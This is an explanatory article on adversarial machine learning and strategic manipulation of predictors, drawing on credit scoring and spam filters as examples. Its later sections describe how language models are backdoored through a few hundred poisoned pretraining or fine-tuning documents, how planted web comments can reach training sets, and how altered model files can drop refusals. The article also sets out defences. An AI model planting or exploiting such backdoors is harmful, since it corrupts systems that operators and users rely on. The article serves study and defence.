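# Adversarial corruption of machine-learning predictors and strategic manipulation by their users

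## How a predictor learns, and who can interfere with it

In machine learning, a predictor is a model that maps a description of a case to a label, a score or an answer. A spam filter maps an email to "spam" or "legitimate", a credit-scoring model maps a borrower's file to a number, and a chatbot maps a question to a reply. The operator of a predictor is the firm or body that trains and deploys it. Banks, employers, schools and websites act on these outputs, which gives many people a reason to want different ones.

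Some of the people who can interfere with a predictor are outsiders who want it to fail, or to do what its operator forbids. Security researchers call these people adversaries. Others are decision subjects, the people or firms the predictions are about, who may adapt to get a better result without wishing anyone harm. The operator can also influence the predictor, often unintentionally, because acting on a prediction can change how people behave, and the next version of the predictor will learn from the changed behaviour. Researchers study these three cases under the names adversarial machine learning, strategic classification and performative prediction, respectively.

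### Learning from examples

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins the history of prediction from data in 1693, when the astronomer Edmond Halley used birth and death records from the city of Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and from these calculated what a life annuity should cost. Without a theory of why people die when they do, Halley relied on the fact that patterns in past observations often carry over to cases nobody has observed yet.

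The operator of a modern predictor starts with examples, each of which pairs a description of a case (its features) with what happened (its label). For a loan, the features might be the borrower's monthly income and number of open credit lines, and the label is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The operator also picks a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between a prediction and the true outcome into a penalty. Training then searches for the model settings, called parameters, that make the average penalty over the examples as small as possible.

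Suppose a model gives three past borrowers default risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and only the third defaulted. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the three losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this average.

Of course the lender has no further interest in these three, whose loans are over. It wants to be right about the next applicants. Statisticians therefore picture past and future cases alike as random draws from a data distribution, a complete account of how often each combination of features and outcome turns up. What the operator would really like to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over that whole distribution:

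R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the predictor, x the features, y the outcome and ℓ the loss. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that nobody can compute the risk, because the distribution is unknown. The average loss on the training examples, called the empirical risk, has to replace it. This is a sensible substitute if there are enough examples and they come from the same distribution as the cases the predictor will be used on later.

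Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that the second condition can fail when the cases are people with a stake in the result. Suppose the third of the three borrowers, who is going to default, learns which features the model uses and changes the file so that the model returns 0.1. The average loss rises from 0.07 to about 0.33, although the model's parameters are unchanged. Or suppose the second borrower would have repaid an ordinary loan, but the lender treats the prediction of 0.4 as a warning and charges an interest rate the borrower cannot afford. The borrower then defaults with the same features, and the average loss is about 0.14. An outsider can also interfere during training by slipping false examples into the training set, which is called data poisoning. Minimizing the average loss then leads to the wrong parameters, even though the average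 loss on the training set may be very low.

### One credit score, once round the loop

Credit scoring is a convenient example of the whole cycle because the US Federal Reserve described it at length in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). According to the report, most scoring models rely mainly on the records of credit-reporting agencies, which cover most American adults. Federal Reserve staff built their own scoring model using the industry's methods, with data on 312 credit characteristics from a sample of 301,536 anonymous people.

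Problems can start with data collection. A fraudster who gets false accounts or payments into the agencies' files changes the data that every later model learns from. Even without fraud, a lender shapes the data through its own decisions, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. About 20 percent of the people in the Federal Reserve sample had neither of the two commercial scores examined, mainly because they had too few active accounts.

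The next stage is training, in which the developer looks for characteristics with a proven relationship to repayment, leaving out those the law excludes, such as race and sex. The label is typically whether a borrower falls seriously behind on an account during some later period. Few outsiders have access to this stage, but an employee or a software supplier might, and anyone who can alter the code or the stored parameters can corrupt the predictor without changing the data.

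At deployment, lenders use the score to accept or refuse applicants, set prices and manage existing accounts. A person may game the score by opening or closing a credit line only because the score depends on it. This changes the predictor's input but not the person's reliability. A person may also improve, for example by paying off debts and becoming a better risk. Developers keep their models proprietary and publish only general information about them. This makes gaming harder, but, as Hardt and colleagues remark, information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

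The lender acts at this stage too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further.

Then the lender retrains the model on the new outcomes. Retraining is the usual remedy when a predictor's accuracy slips, and it fits the model to recent data. But those data reflect everything people did in the previous round, including planting records and rearranging files, as well as any defaults that the lender's own rates caused. Actions during deployment can therefore also affect training one round later, whether or not anyone intended them to.

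We can distinguish these cases by asking who acts, what they want, what they change, and at which stage they change it. For the credit score, the answers might be as follows.

| Who acts | What they want | What they change | At which stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | Loans it will never repay | Records in the agencies' files | Data collection |
| Disloyal supplier | A hidden way past the model | Code or parameters | Training |
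| Rival lender | A copy of the model | Nothing; it sends queries and keeps the answers | Deployment |
| Applicant | Approval, or a lower rate | Their own file, or their actual finances | Deployment, and so the next training round |
| The lender itself | Profit | The terms of the loan, and through them the outcome | Deployment, and so the next training round |

The second column is the hardest for an outsider to fill in, because a file with three newly opened credit lines looks the same whether it belongs to a professional fraudster or to someone who read published advice.

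### How security research describes an adversary

Security researchers ask similar questions about one kind of actor, the adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the adversary's goals, access and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, such as credit-scoring models, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots.

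In this scheme, an adversary's goal is to break a particular property of the system. An attack on availability keeps other users from getting timely and reliable service, for example by poisoning so much training data that the model becomes useless, or by sending inputs that take a huge amount of computation. An attack on integrity makes the model give outputs that suit the adversary, either through poisoning during training or through evasion, the altering of an input to a finished model. An attack on privacy (called confidentiality elsewhere in computer security) extracts information about the training data or the model. It includes model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers to queries. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the adversary wants to get around the owner's restrictions on outputs. For example, a person may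 coax forbidden instructions out of a chatbot without making it less accurate or less available to anyone.

An adversary's access limits what it can try. Some adversaries control part of the training data, with or without control over the labels. Others can change the parameters, the source code, or the inputs at deployment. The weakest position is query access, where the adversary can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as any customer can. With generative systems, an adversary can also write text into web pages or documents that an assistant fetches while composing an answer, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. Some attacks need two kinds of access. To exploit a backdoor (misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), the adversary typically puts the trigger into training data and later into an input.

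Adversaries also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box adversary knows everything, a black-box adversary knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a gray-box adversary falls anywhere in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping the system's details secret gives only limited protection. According to the same taxonomy, recent black-box methods can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

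Real attacks are often cruder than either. The taxonomy cites a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. This suggests that simple tricks are enough for many purposes. It doesn't show that sophisticated attacks are rare, because the study covered only one detector and left out pages that the detector misclassified with high confidence.

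This way of describing goals leaves out the attacker's incentives. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool checks that several state workforce agencies used. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues list these as real-world evasion attacks, and in their terms the goal was to violate integrity. But the people wanted unemployment money, not the failure of a face-recognition system as such, and presumably fewer would have tried if the payments had been smaller or the disguises more expensive. Accounting for these incentives requires a way to write down what the other side gains and what it pays.

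### Payoffs, best responses and who moves first

Game theory supplies one. A party's utility is a number for how much it values an outcome, and its best response to a rule is the action that leaves it with the most utility after costs. A person with features x will change them to whichever x′ gives the largest value of

u(x′) − c(x, x′)

where u is the worth of the decision that x′ earns under the rule, and c is the cost of getting from x to x′. Someone for whom every change costs more than it brings will leave things alone.

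In this example, a lender can choose among three rules. It can decide by the number of credit lines, which predicts repayment very well if nobody tampers with it. It can decide by whether the applicant has a long repayment history, which predicts slightly less well but is hard to fake. Or it can check every case by hand, which is reliable but slow. The applicant then either leaves the file alone or alters it. The numbers below are invented, and each cell lists the lender's payoff first and the applicant's second.

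| Lender's rule | Applicant leaves the file alone | Applicant alters the file |
|---|---|---|
| Number of credit lines | 10, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Repayment history | 7, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Check by hand | 6, 3 | 6, 1 |

A lender that trains on old, untouched data will look at the first column and choose credit lines, expecting a payoff of 10. The applicant's best response is to alter the file, which gives the applicant 6 instead of 4 and leaves the lender with 2.

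A lender that wants to guard against the worst case will find the smallest payoff in each row, which is 2, 3 and 6, and choose the row where it is largest, which means checking everything by hand. Game theorists call this a minimax strategy. It is the right strategy in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent will always choose the most damaging action available. The game in the table isn't zero-sum, because if the lender goes by repayment history and the applicant fakes one, both do worse than if the applicant had done nothing.

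A lender that considers the applicant's interests does better. Under the repayment-history rule, the applicant could hurt the lender by faking but has no reason to, because faking yields the applicant 1 and leaving the file alone yields 4. The lender can therefore choose that rule and expect 7. This is the solution of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding.

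The order of moves matters here. If the two sides had chosen simultaneously, no pair of choices in the table would have been a Nash equilibrium, a combination that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. When the lender goes by credit lines, applicants alter their files. The lender then prefers to check by hand, so applicants leave their files alone, and the lender prefers credit lines again. A lender that keeps reacting to last year's applicants can repeat this cycle for a long time.

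*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) argues that spammers and fraudsters do not want the exact reverse of what defenders want. A fraudster wants to maximise profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking honest mail. A provider that plays minimax will therefore often be too pessimistic. A Nash strategy's guarantee holds only if the adversary also plays rationally, there is a single equilibrium, and the adversary learns nothing about the filter before acting. A spammer who can send test messages to their own account breaks the last condition. The paper therefore uses a leader-follower model, with the filter as leader.

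That model also makes strong assumptions. The leader has to know, at least roughly, what the follower values and what each change costs, and the follower has to respond optimally to a rule it can see. If faking a repayment history became cheap, raising the applicant's payoff in the table from 1 to 5, the lender would get 3 instead of the expected 7. Checking by hand would still bring 6, so a pessimistic lender who chooses it gives up 1 if the assumptions hold, but gets some protection if they don't.

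### From the spam filter to three literatures

Most of these ideas had already appeared in some form in work on spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the data did not change in response to the data miner, while spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters. They modelled the contest as a game in which both sides had utilities and costs. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through and, in the simplest version, lost 1 for each added word, so a message that needed too many extra words was not worth disguising. The filter's owner gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10 for each legitimate message blocked (100 or 1,000 in other runs).

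For each incoming message, Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter added up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose easiest disguise would have been exactly that text, and counted the total as evidence of spam. They tested it on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and missed all 481 once the simulated spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

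The set-up helped make this striking recovery possible. Each side knew the other's payoffs, nobody had tampered with the training data, and the spammer used the disguise that the filter was designed to counter. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware one still missed 164. When the researchers ran the word-adding contest for many rounds, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. Words that spammers added became common in spam and stopped making messages look legitimate, so the spammers dropped them, after which the words became useful again.

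The payoffs in this paper are not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues later cited it as an example of zero-sum modelling. When the filter blocks a legitimate message, its owner loses at least 10 in payoff and the spammer gains nothing. Other work of the period assumed that an adversary wants to harm the learner as much as possible.

From here the research divided, and the branches can be distinguished by who the other player is. Researchers in adversarial machine learning continued to treat the other player as an attacker and studied how much an attacker could do. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly and studied how a spammer could learn enough about it by reverse engineering. According to Vassilev et al., Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently showed in 2013 how to compute effective evasions from a model's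 gradients, which indicate how the output shifts when each part of the input changes slightly. Neural networks that had classified images correctly misclassified them after changes too small for a person to notice. The field has since grown enormously, and Vassilev et al. counted more than 11,354 papers from 2021 to July 2024.

Strategic classification replaced the attacker with an ordinary person who has something to gain. Brückner and Scheffer still wrote about spam in 2011, but their leader-follower game carried over easily to other settings. Hardt and colleagues wrote about school admissions in the 2016 paper that gave the field its name. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to select pupils, and parents might then buy books that nobody reads. A good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the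 student, so a zero-sum model does not fit admissions.

Work on performative prediction shifted attention to the operator. Perdomo and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2020, let the data distribution depend, through any mechanism, on the model the operator deploys. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

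Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is mathematically a special case of performative prediction, because applicants adapting to a rule is one way a deployed model changes its own data. Their more general formalism describes which data follow from which model, but not who changed the data or why. If a lender's default figures worsen after it launches a new score, the cause may be fraud, applicants gaming the score, or the lender's own interest rates. All three would appear in its records as a shift in the distribution, and retraining on that shift does not tell the lender whether to call the police, choose features that are harder to fake, or lower its rates.

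## Poisoned training data

A spammer who pads messages with innocent words to get past a filter also changes what the next filter learns if the owner retrains on incoming mail. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail.

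Data poisoning of this kind suits adversaries who can't alter the model directly but can write something its operator will collect, such as a web page or a false loan record.

### What the poisoner wants

In indiscriminate poisoning, the adversary wants the model to perform badly for everyone, so that its owner has to stop using it. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. A simple method is to add examples with wrong labels, such as defaulted loans marked as repaid, although these may need to make up a large share of the data. The owner can usually notice the attack after training, because accuracy falls on any test set that the adversary hasn't tampered with.

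In targeted poisoning, the adversary wants the model to get one case or a small group of cases wrong, preferably without changing its other predictions. For example, a fraudster might want a lender's model to approve one particular application, which would hardly affect the model's overall accuracy. An adversary who controls the labels can add several records that resemble the application and mark them all as repaid. But often the adversary controls only the examples. Anyone can submit a file to the services that collect suspected malware, for instance, but the services label it themselves. The adversary then has to alter examples so that they mislead the model even when they are all correctly labeled. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

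A backdoor lets the adversary wait until after training to choose which cases to corrupt. In 2017, according to Vassilev and colleagues, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they had picked. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. An owner who doesn't know about the patch can test the model for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

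These definitions are based on the attacker's aim, and the same false records could serve more than one aim. In algorithmic collective action, users coordinate changes to their own data to get better treatment from a model. They use some of the same techniques, though they generally don't want the model to fail.

### How much harm a given share can do

The usual mathematical description of poisoning gives the adversary a limited share of the data and complete freedom within that share. If honest examples come from a distribution P and the adversary's examples from a distribution Q, the operator trains on draws from the mixture

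P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

where ε is the adversary's share. Statisticians have used this contamination model since Peter Huber's work on robust estimation in 1964. Because it sets no limit on Q, a method that is safe under this model has to be safe whatever the adversary writes.

Suppose a lender wants to know the typical monthly income of its borrowers and has five records: $2,000, $2,400, $2,500, $2,700 and $2,900. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both $2,500. If an adversary changes the last record to $52,900, the mean jumps to $12,500, but the median is still $2,500. A larger false value would raise the mean further, without limit. Whichever single record the adversary falsifies, the median can't fall below $2,400 or rise above $2,700. To move the median to any value they like, the adversary would have to falsify three of the five records.

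Many predictors are more like the mean than the median in this respect. Fitting a single number to these incomes by minimising the average squared error gives the mean, while minimising the average absolute error gives the median. The choice of loss function therefore partly determines how vulnerable a predictor is to poisoned data.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) works out how quickly indiscriminate poisoning makes a trained model worse. If the loss is a smooth function with a clear minimum, a small share ε of poisoned data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is almost flat near its minimum, the extra loss on clean data grows only as ε². A very small share of poison therefore does hardly any damage, but doubling the share quadruples the damage.

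Real language models did not follow this rule. Halder and colleagues trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the damage by perplexity, a score that rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. The increase followed a power of ε whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. The researchers suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of poison, but it also loses some of the information in the rare ones. They prove that this trade-off produces such exponents in a simplified model, but for language models it remains a hypothesis.

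Averages also don't show what poisoning can do to a single case. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an adversary who sees the whole training set and the one case it wants the model to get wrong, and can then alter a share η of the examples. In their simplest example, the learner sees many past tosses of a coin and has to predict one more. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side has come up more often. In 10,000 tosses the number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so by altering about 100 tosses, or 1 percent, the adversary can nearly always tip the majority to the wrong side. This raises the learner's error rate from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent.

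Earlier work had shown that any learner that always gives the same answer for the same data can have this problem when no rule fits the data perfectly. Randomising helps because, if the probability of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads in the data, a small change to the data changes the prediction only slightly. But if the probability rises too gradually, the learner will do badly on coins that really are biased. With η at 1 percent, a good learner has to go from almost always predicting tails to almost always predicting heads as the share of heads goes from 40 to 60 percent. Over those 20 steps of one percentage point, the probability has to shift by about 5 points in at least one step, and an adversary can exploit that shift.

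For more complicated problems, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is about √(dη), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, the excess error is 10 percentage points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The learner that achieves this rate chooses its rule at random, favouring rules that fit the data well. This method is related to differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result.

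### Two hundred and fifty documents

The contamination model defines the amount of poison as a share of the data, and researchers who studied language models used to measure it the same way. This made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant many documents unnoticed. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1 percent of the data is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

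Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient use of computing power, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

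Every poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would therefore write gibberish after the trigger, which is useless but harmless. To measure the effect, the team gave each model 300 openings of texts it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

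The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. If the pattern continues, poisoning will get easier as training sets grow, because the adversary will need about the same number of documents and have more places to put them.

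The team chose the gibberish trigger because they could measure its effect during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them. In smaller experiments, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work over 80 percent of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

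Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia tests, the attack worked almost every time at first, and its success rate then fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had spread the poison through the data, but the team compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Fine-tuning a Llama model on clean data eventually brought the success rate close to zero. So did simulated safety training on Pythia, which taught the model to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30 percent.

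That simulation favoured the defender, because the training examples directly targeted the behaviour the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an adversary has planted may have no such examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They planted backdoors only in the pretraining data, then gave the models the usual clean later training, which turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoors survived and worked more often in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. In the main runs, about 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, which is far more than 250 documents. With a dose close to that of Souly and colleagues, the largest model still misbehaved some of the time.

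### From a web comment to a training set

All of these experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely poison is to get into that data. The adversary posts comments on other people's web pages and cannot control which pages a developer collects. An attempt's chance of success is the product of three probabilities: that the page takes comments, that the comment survives when software turns the page into plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

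The team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with their own and ran a standard text-extraction tool, which kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 5.5 percent passed the format, language and quality filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three figures gives the estimated share of all pages that have comment sections and would carry a planted comment through both extraction and filtering, 0.13 percent.

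By this estimate, an adversary would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, because most of the pages would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. The filters did little to stop planted comments in particular, since they are applied to whole pages. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5 percent passed, compared with 7.2 percent of those with the original comments. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, would not have worked for the adversary, because the text of ads sold through automated exchanges never appeared in the extracted pages.

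A real attempt would probably be harder. The team posted nothing on live websites and did not account for any hidden bot defences when counting comment sections. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account. The figure of 250 also comes from a different experiment. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments contain much less poisoned text. On the other hand, some developers may filter less strictly than the makers of Dolma 3.

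Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments would affect a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with planted claims that one company's products are better than a rival's, for example Citroën's than Renault's. Without poison, the largest model rated the favoured company's answer as more likely in 52.5 percent of test comparisons. This rose to 63.7 percent when planted claims made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, and to 71.5 percent when they made up 0.1 percent. But after instruction tuning on clean data, the step that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the model's bias was only 2 or 3 percentage points at either poisoning level. At the higher level, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

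In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the larger models kept more of the poison's effect. The results may differ because instruction tuning contains many ordinary questions, which help correct a general bias, but almost never contains the trigger needed to correct a backdoor. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the amount of poison and the kind of later training.

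### Keeping poison out of the data

One defence is to track provenance, meaning where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. An operator can store a short digital fingerprint of every file and recompute it before training. If someone has altered a file, its fingerprints won't match. This is especially useful for public datasets that are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the pages. Graf and colleagues recount earlier research showing that an adversary can buy addresses on such lists after their registration lapses and then put anything there.

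A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the file was free of poison to begin with, and a record of the source is little help if a reputable site lets anyone comment. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers handle comments separately from the main text of a page and give less weight to pages where people can post without logging in. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Website owners could require accounts or limit how quickly one visitor can post. These measures would also exclude or give less weight to some harmless material, since most comments aren't poison.

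Filtering examines the examples themselves. One of the oldest methods, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, adds each candidate example to the training set and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This works against attacks meant to reduce accuracy, but it can miss backdoors because they leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Other filters look for examples that differ from the rest or form a suspicious cluster. They work best when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned, so an adversary can use less poison to improve the chance of evading them, though this weakens the attack. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), filters remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, whose examples look statistically normal.

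Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If most training photos of one bird species carry the same photographer's watermark, for example, a classifier may learn to rely on the watermark, and no one can tell from the data alone whether this was intended.

An operator can rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which to remove. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example, with similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five kinds of backdoor and four models, the average share of triggered requests that got a harmful answer fell from 74.6 to 30.7 percent. Without the guide examples, it fell only to 40.2 percent. In one timed test, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.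 A rival method that screens the model's output as it is generated took almost 34 minutes in the same test, and on average it left 49 percent of the attacks working.

Rewriting removes gibberish more reliably than fluent false claims, as one would expect, since a good paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. When Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned web pages, planted gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of them, while fluent false claims survived in 65.3 percent. Paraphrasing would probably have removed Souly and colleagues' gibberish, but it might preserve a false statement about a medicine and make it read more fluently.

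*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) shows that filtering training data is not enough on its own, and recommends that developers also audit the trained model.

Auditors have several methods for detecting corrupted models, each with limits. Some search for a small pattern that makes a model assign almost any input to one class, which would suggest a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that this generally assumes a fixed trigger, so it may miss one that varies with the input or depends on meaning. Others train a second model to tell clean models from corrupted ones, but this can require thousands of example models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes a check that compares a model's answers with outside sources, such as a database of biomedical facts, and needs no trigger. It can expose false claims, though only on subjects the database covers.

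### Training that tolerates some poison

An operator can also assume that some poisoned data will get through and choose a training method that limits the damage. The simplest example is the median. Another is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. If the lender drops the highest and lowest of its five incomes, the average of the remaining three is about $2,533 whether or not someone changes $2,900 to $52,900.

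The counterpart for a predictor is a trimmed loss. The operator trains a model, sets aside the examples with the largest losses, trains again on the rest, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. An example with a badly wrong label will usually have a large loss and be removed. A correct but unusual example may also be removed, such as a self-employed borrower with an irregular income who always repays. Halder and colleagues describe the same trade-off. The method also does little against a backdoor that the model has learned well, because the poisoned examples then have small losses.

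Another defence splits the training data among many models and doesn't require anyone to recognise poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training record to one of a fixed number of groups by a formula that depends only on the record's content. A separate model is trained on each group, and the models vote on every new case. Since each record belongs to a single group, adding a false record can affect only one model, however cleverly the adversary has written it.

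Suppose 101 models vote on a loan application, with 61 for approval and 40 for refusal. In the worst case, each false record an adversary inserts turns one approving model into a refusing one. Ten such changes leave the vote at 51 to 50 for approval, and an eleventh flips the decision. The number of insertions the decision can withstand is half the lead, rounded down (here half of 21, or ten), with a small correction for possible ties. Altering an existing record can change two votes, because it in effect deletes the record from one model's training data and adds a new one to another's. The guarantee therefore covers only five alterations.

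The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. An application on which the models split 52 to 49 is safe against just one inserted record. Even a large lead shows only that poison can't change the answer, which may still be wrong. The training process also has to be exactly repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the records within each group and fix all the random choices in advance, because otherwise a single false record might alter the outcome in ways the proof doesn't cover.

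They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions against which the method guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Image set | Number of models | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
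| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

With more models, an adversary has to overturn more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 to 50 examples. Photographs are harder, and with 1,000 models the vote is wrong more often than right even without poisoning. The results are much better if the adversary can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 false labels.

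Voting also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), assuming the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data. If it would, the adversary does not need poison, and the attack is really evasion. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the vote count by adding a second round in which all the models choose between the two leading answers, so that models that voted for other answers in the first round still influence the result. The same paper notes that defences without a proof tend to fail once adversaries adapt to them, and that voting has been considered the most scalable kind of provable defence.

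Such a guarantee is hard to achieve for large language models, however, because it can never cover more changes than half the number of models. To guarantee safety against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 separate models, each trained on about 0.2 percent of the text, and all of them would have to agree on the answer.

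## Models that are altered or copied

An adversary who can modify a trained model directly does not need to poison its training data. Changing a model's parameters, or the updates that form them during training, is called model tampering and violates the predictor's integrity. Model extraction, which copies a model by using its answers, violates confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so the operator's customers keep getting the same predictions.

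### Altered files and flipped bits

Suppose a lender scores its applicants by the formula

score = 600 + 10 × income − 40 × missed payments

where income is in thousands of dollars a month. A disloyal employee who changes the 40 to 0 makes missed payments irrelevant to every later decision. Anyone who reads this formula will notice the change, but a language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them whether some are wrong.

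Most operators download such a model rather than train it from scratch. The file may pass through several parties, such as the developer, a website that hosts models, and a volunteer who compressed it for smaller computers. Someone who gains control of any of these steps can substitute an altered file, which may contain a backdoor or no longer refuse dangerous requests. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when the user opens the file, so the download can compromise the whole computer.

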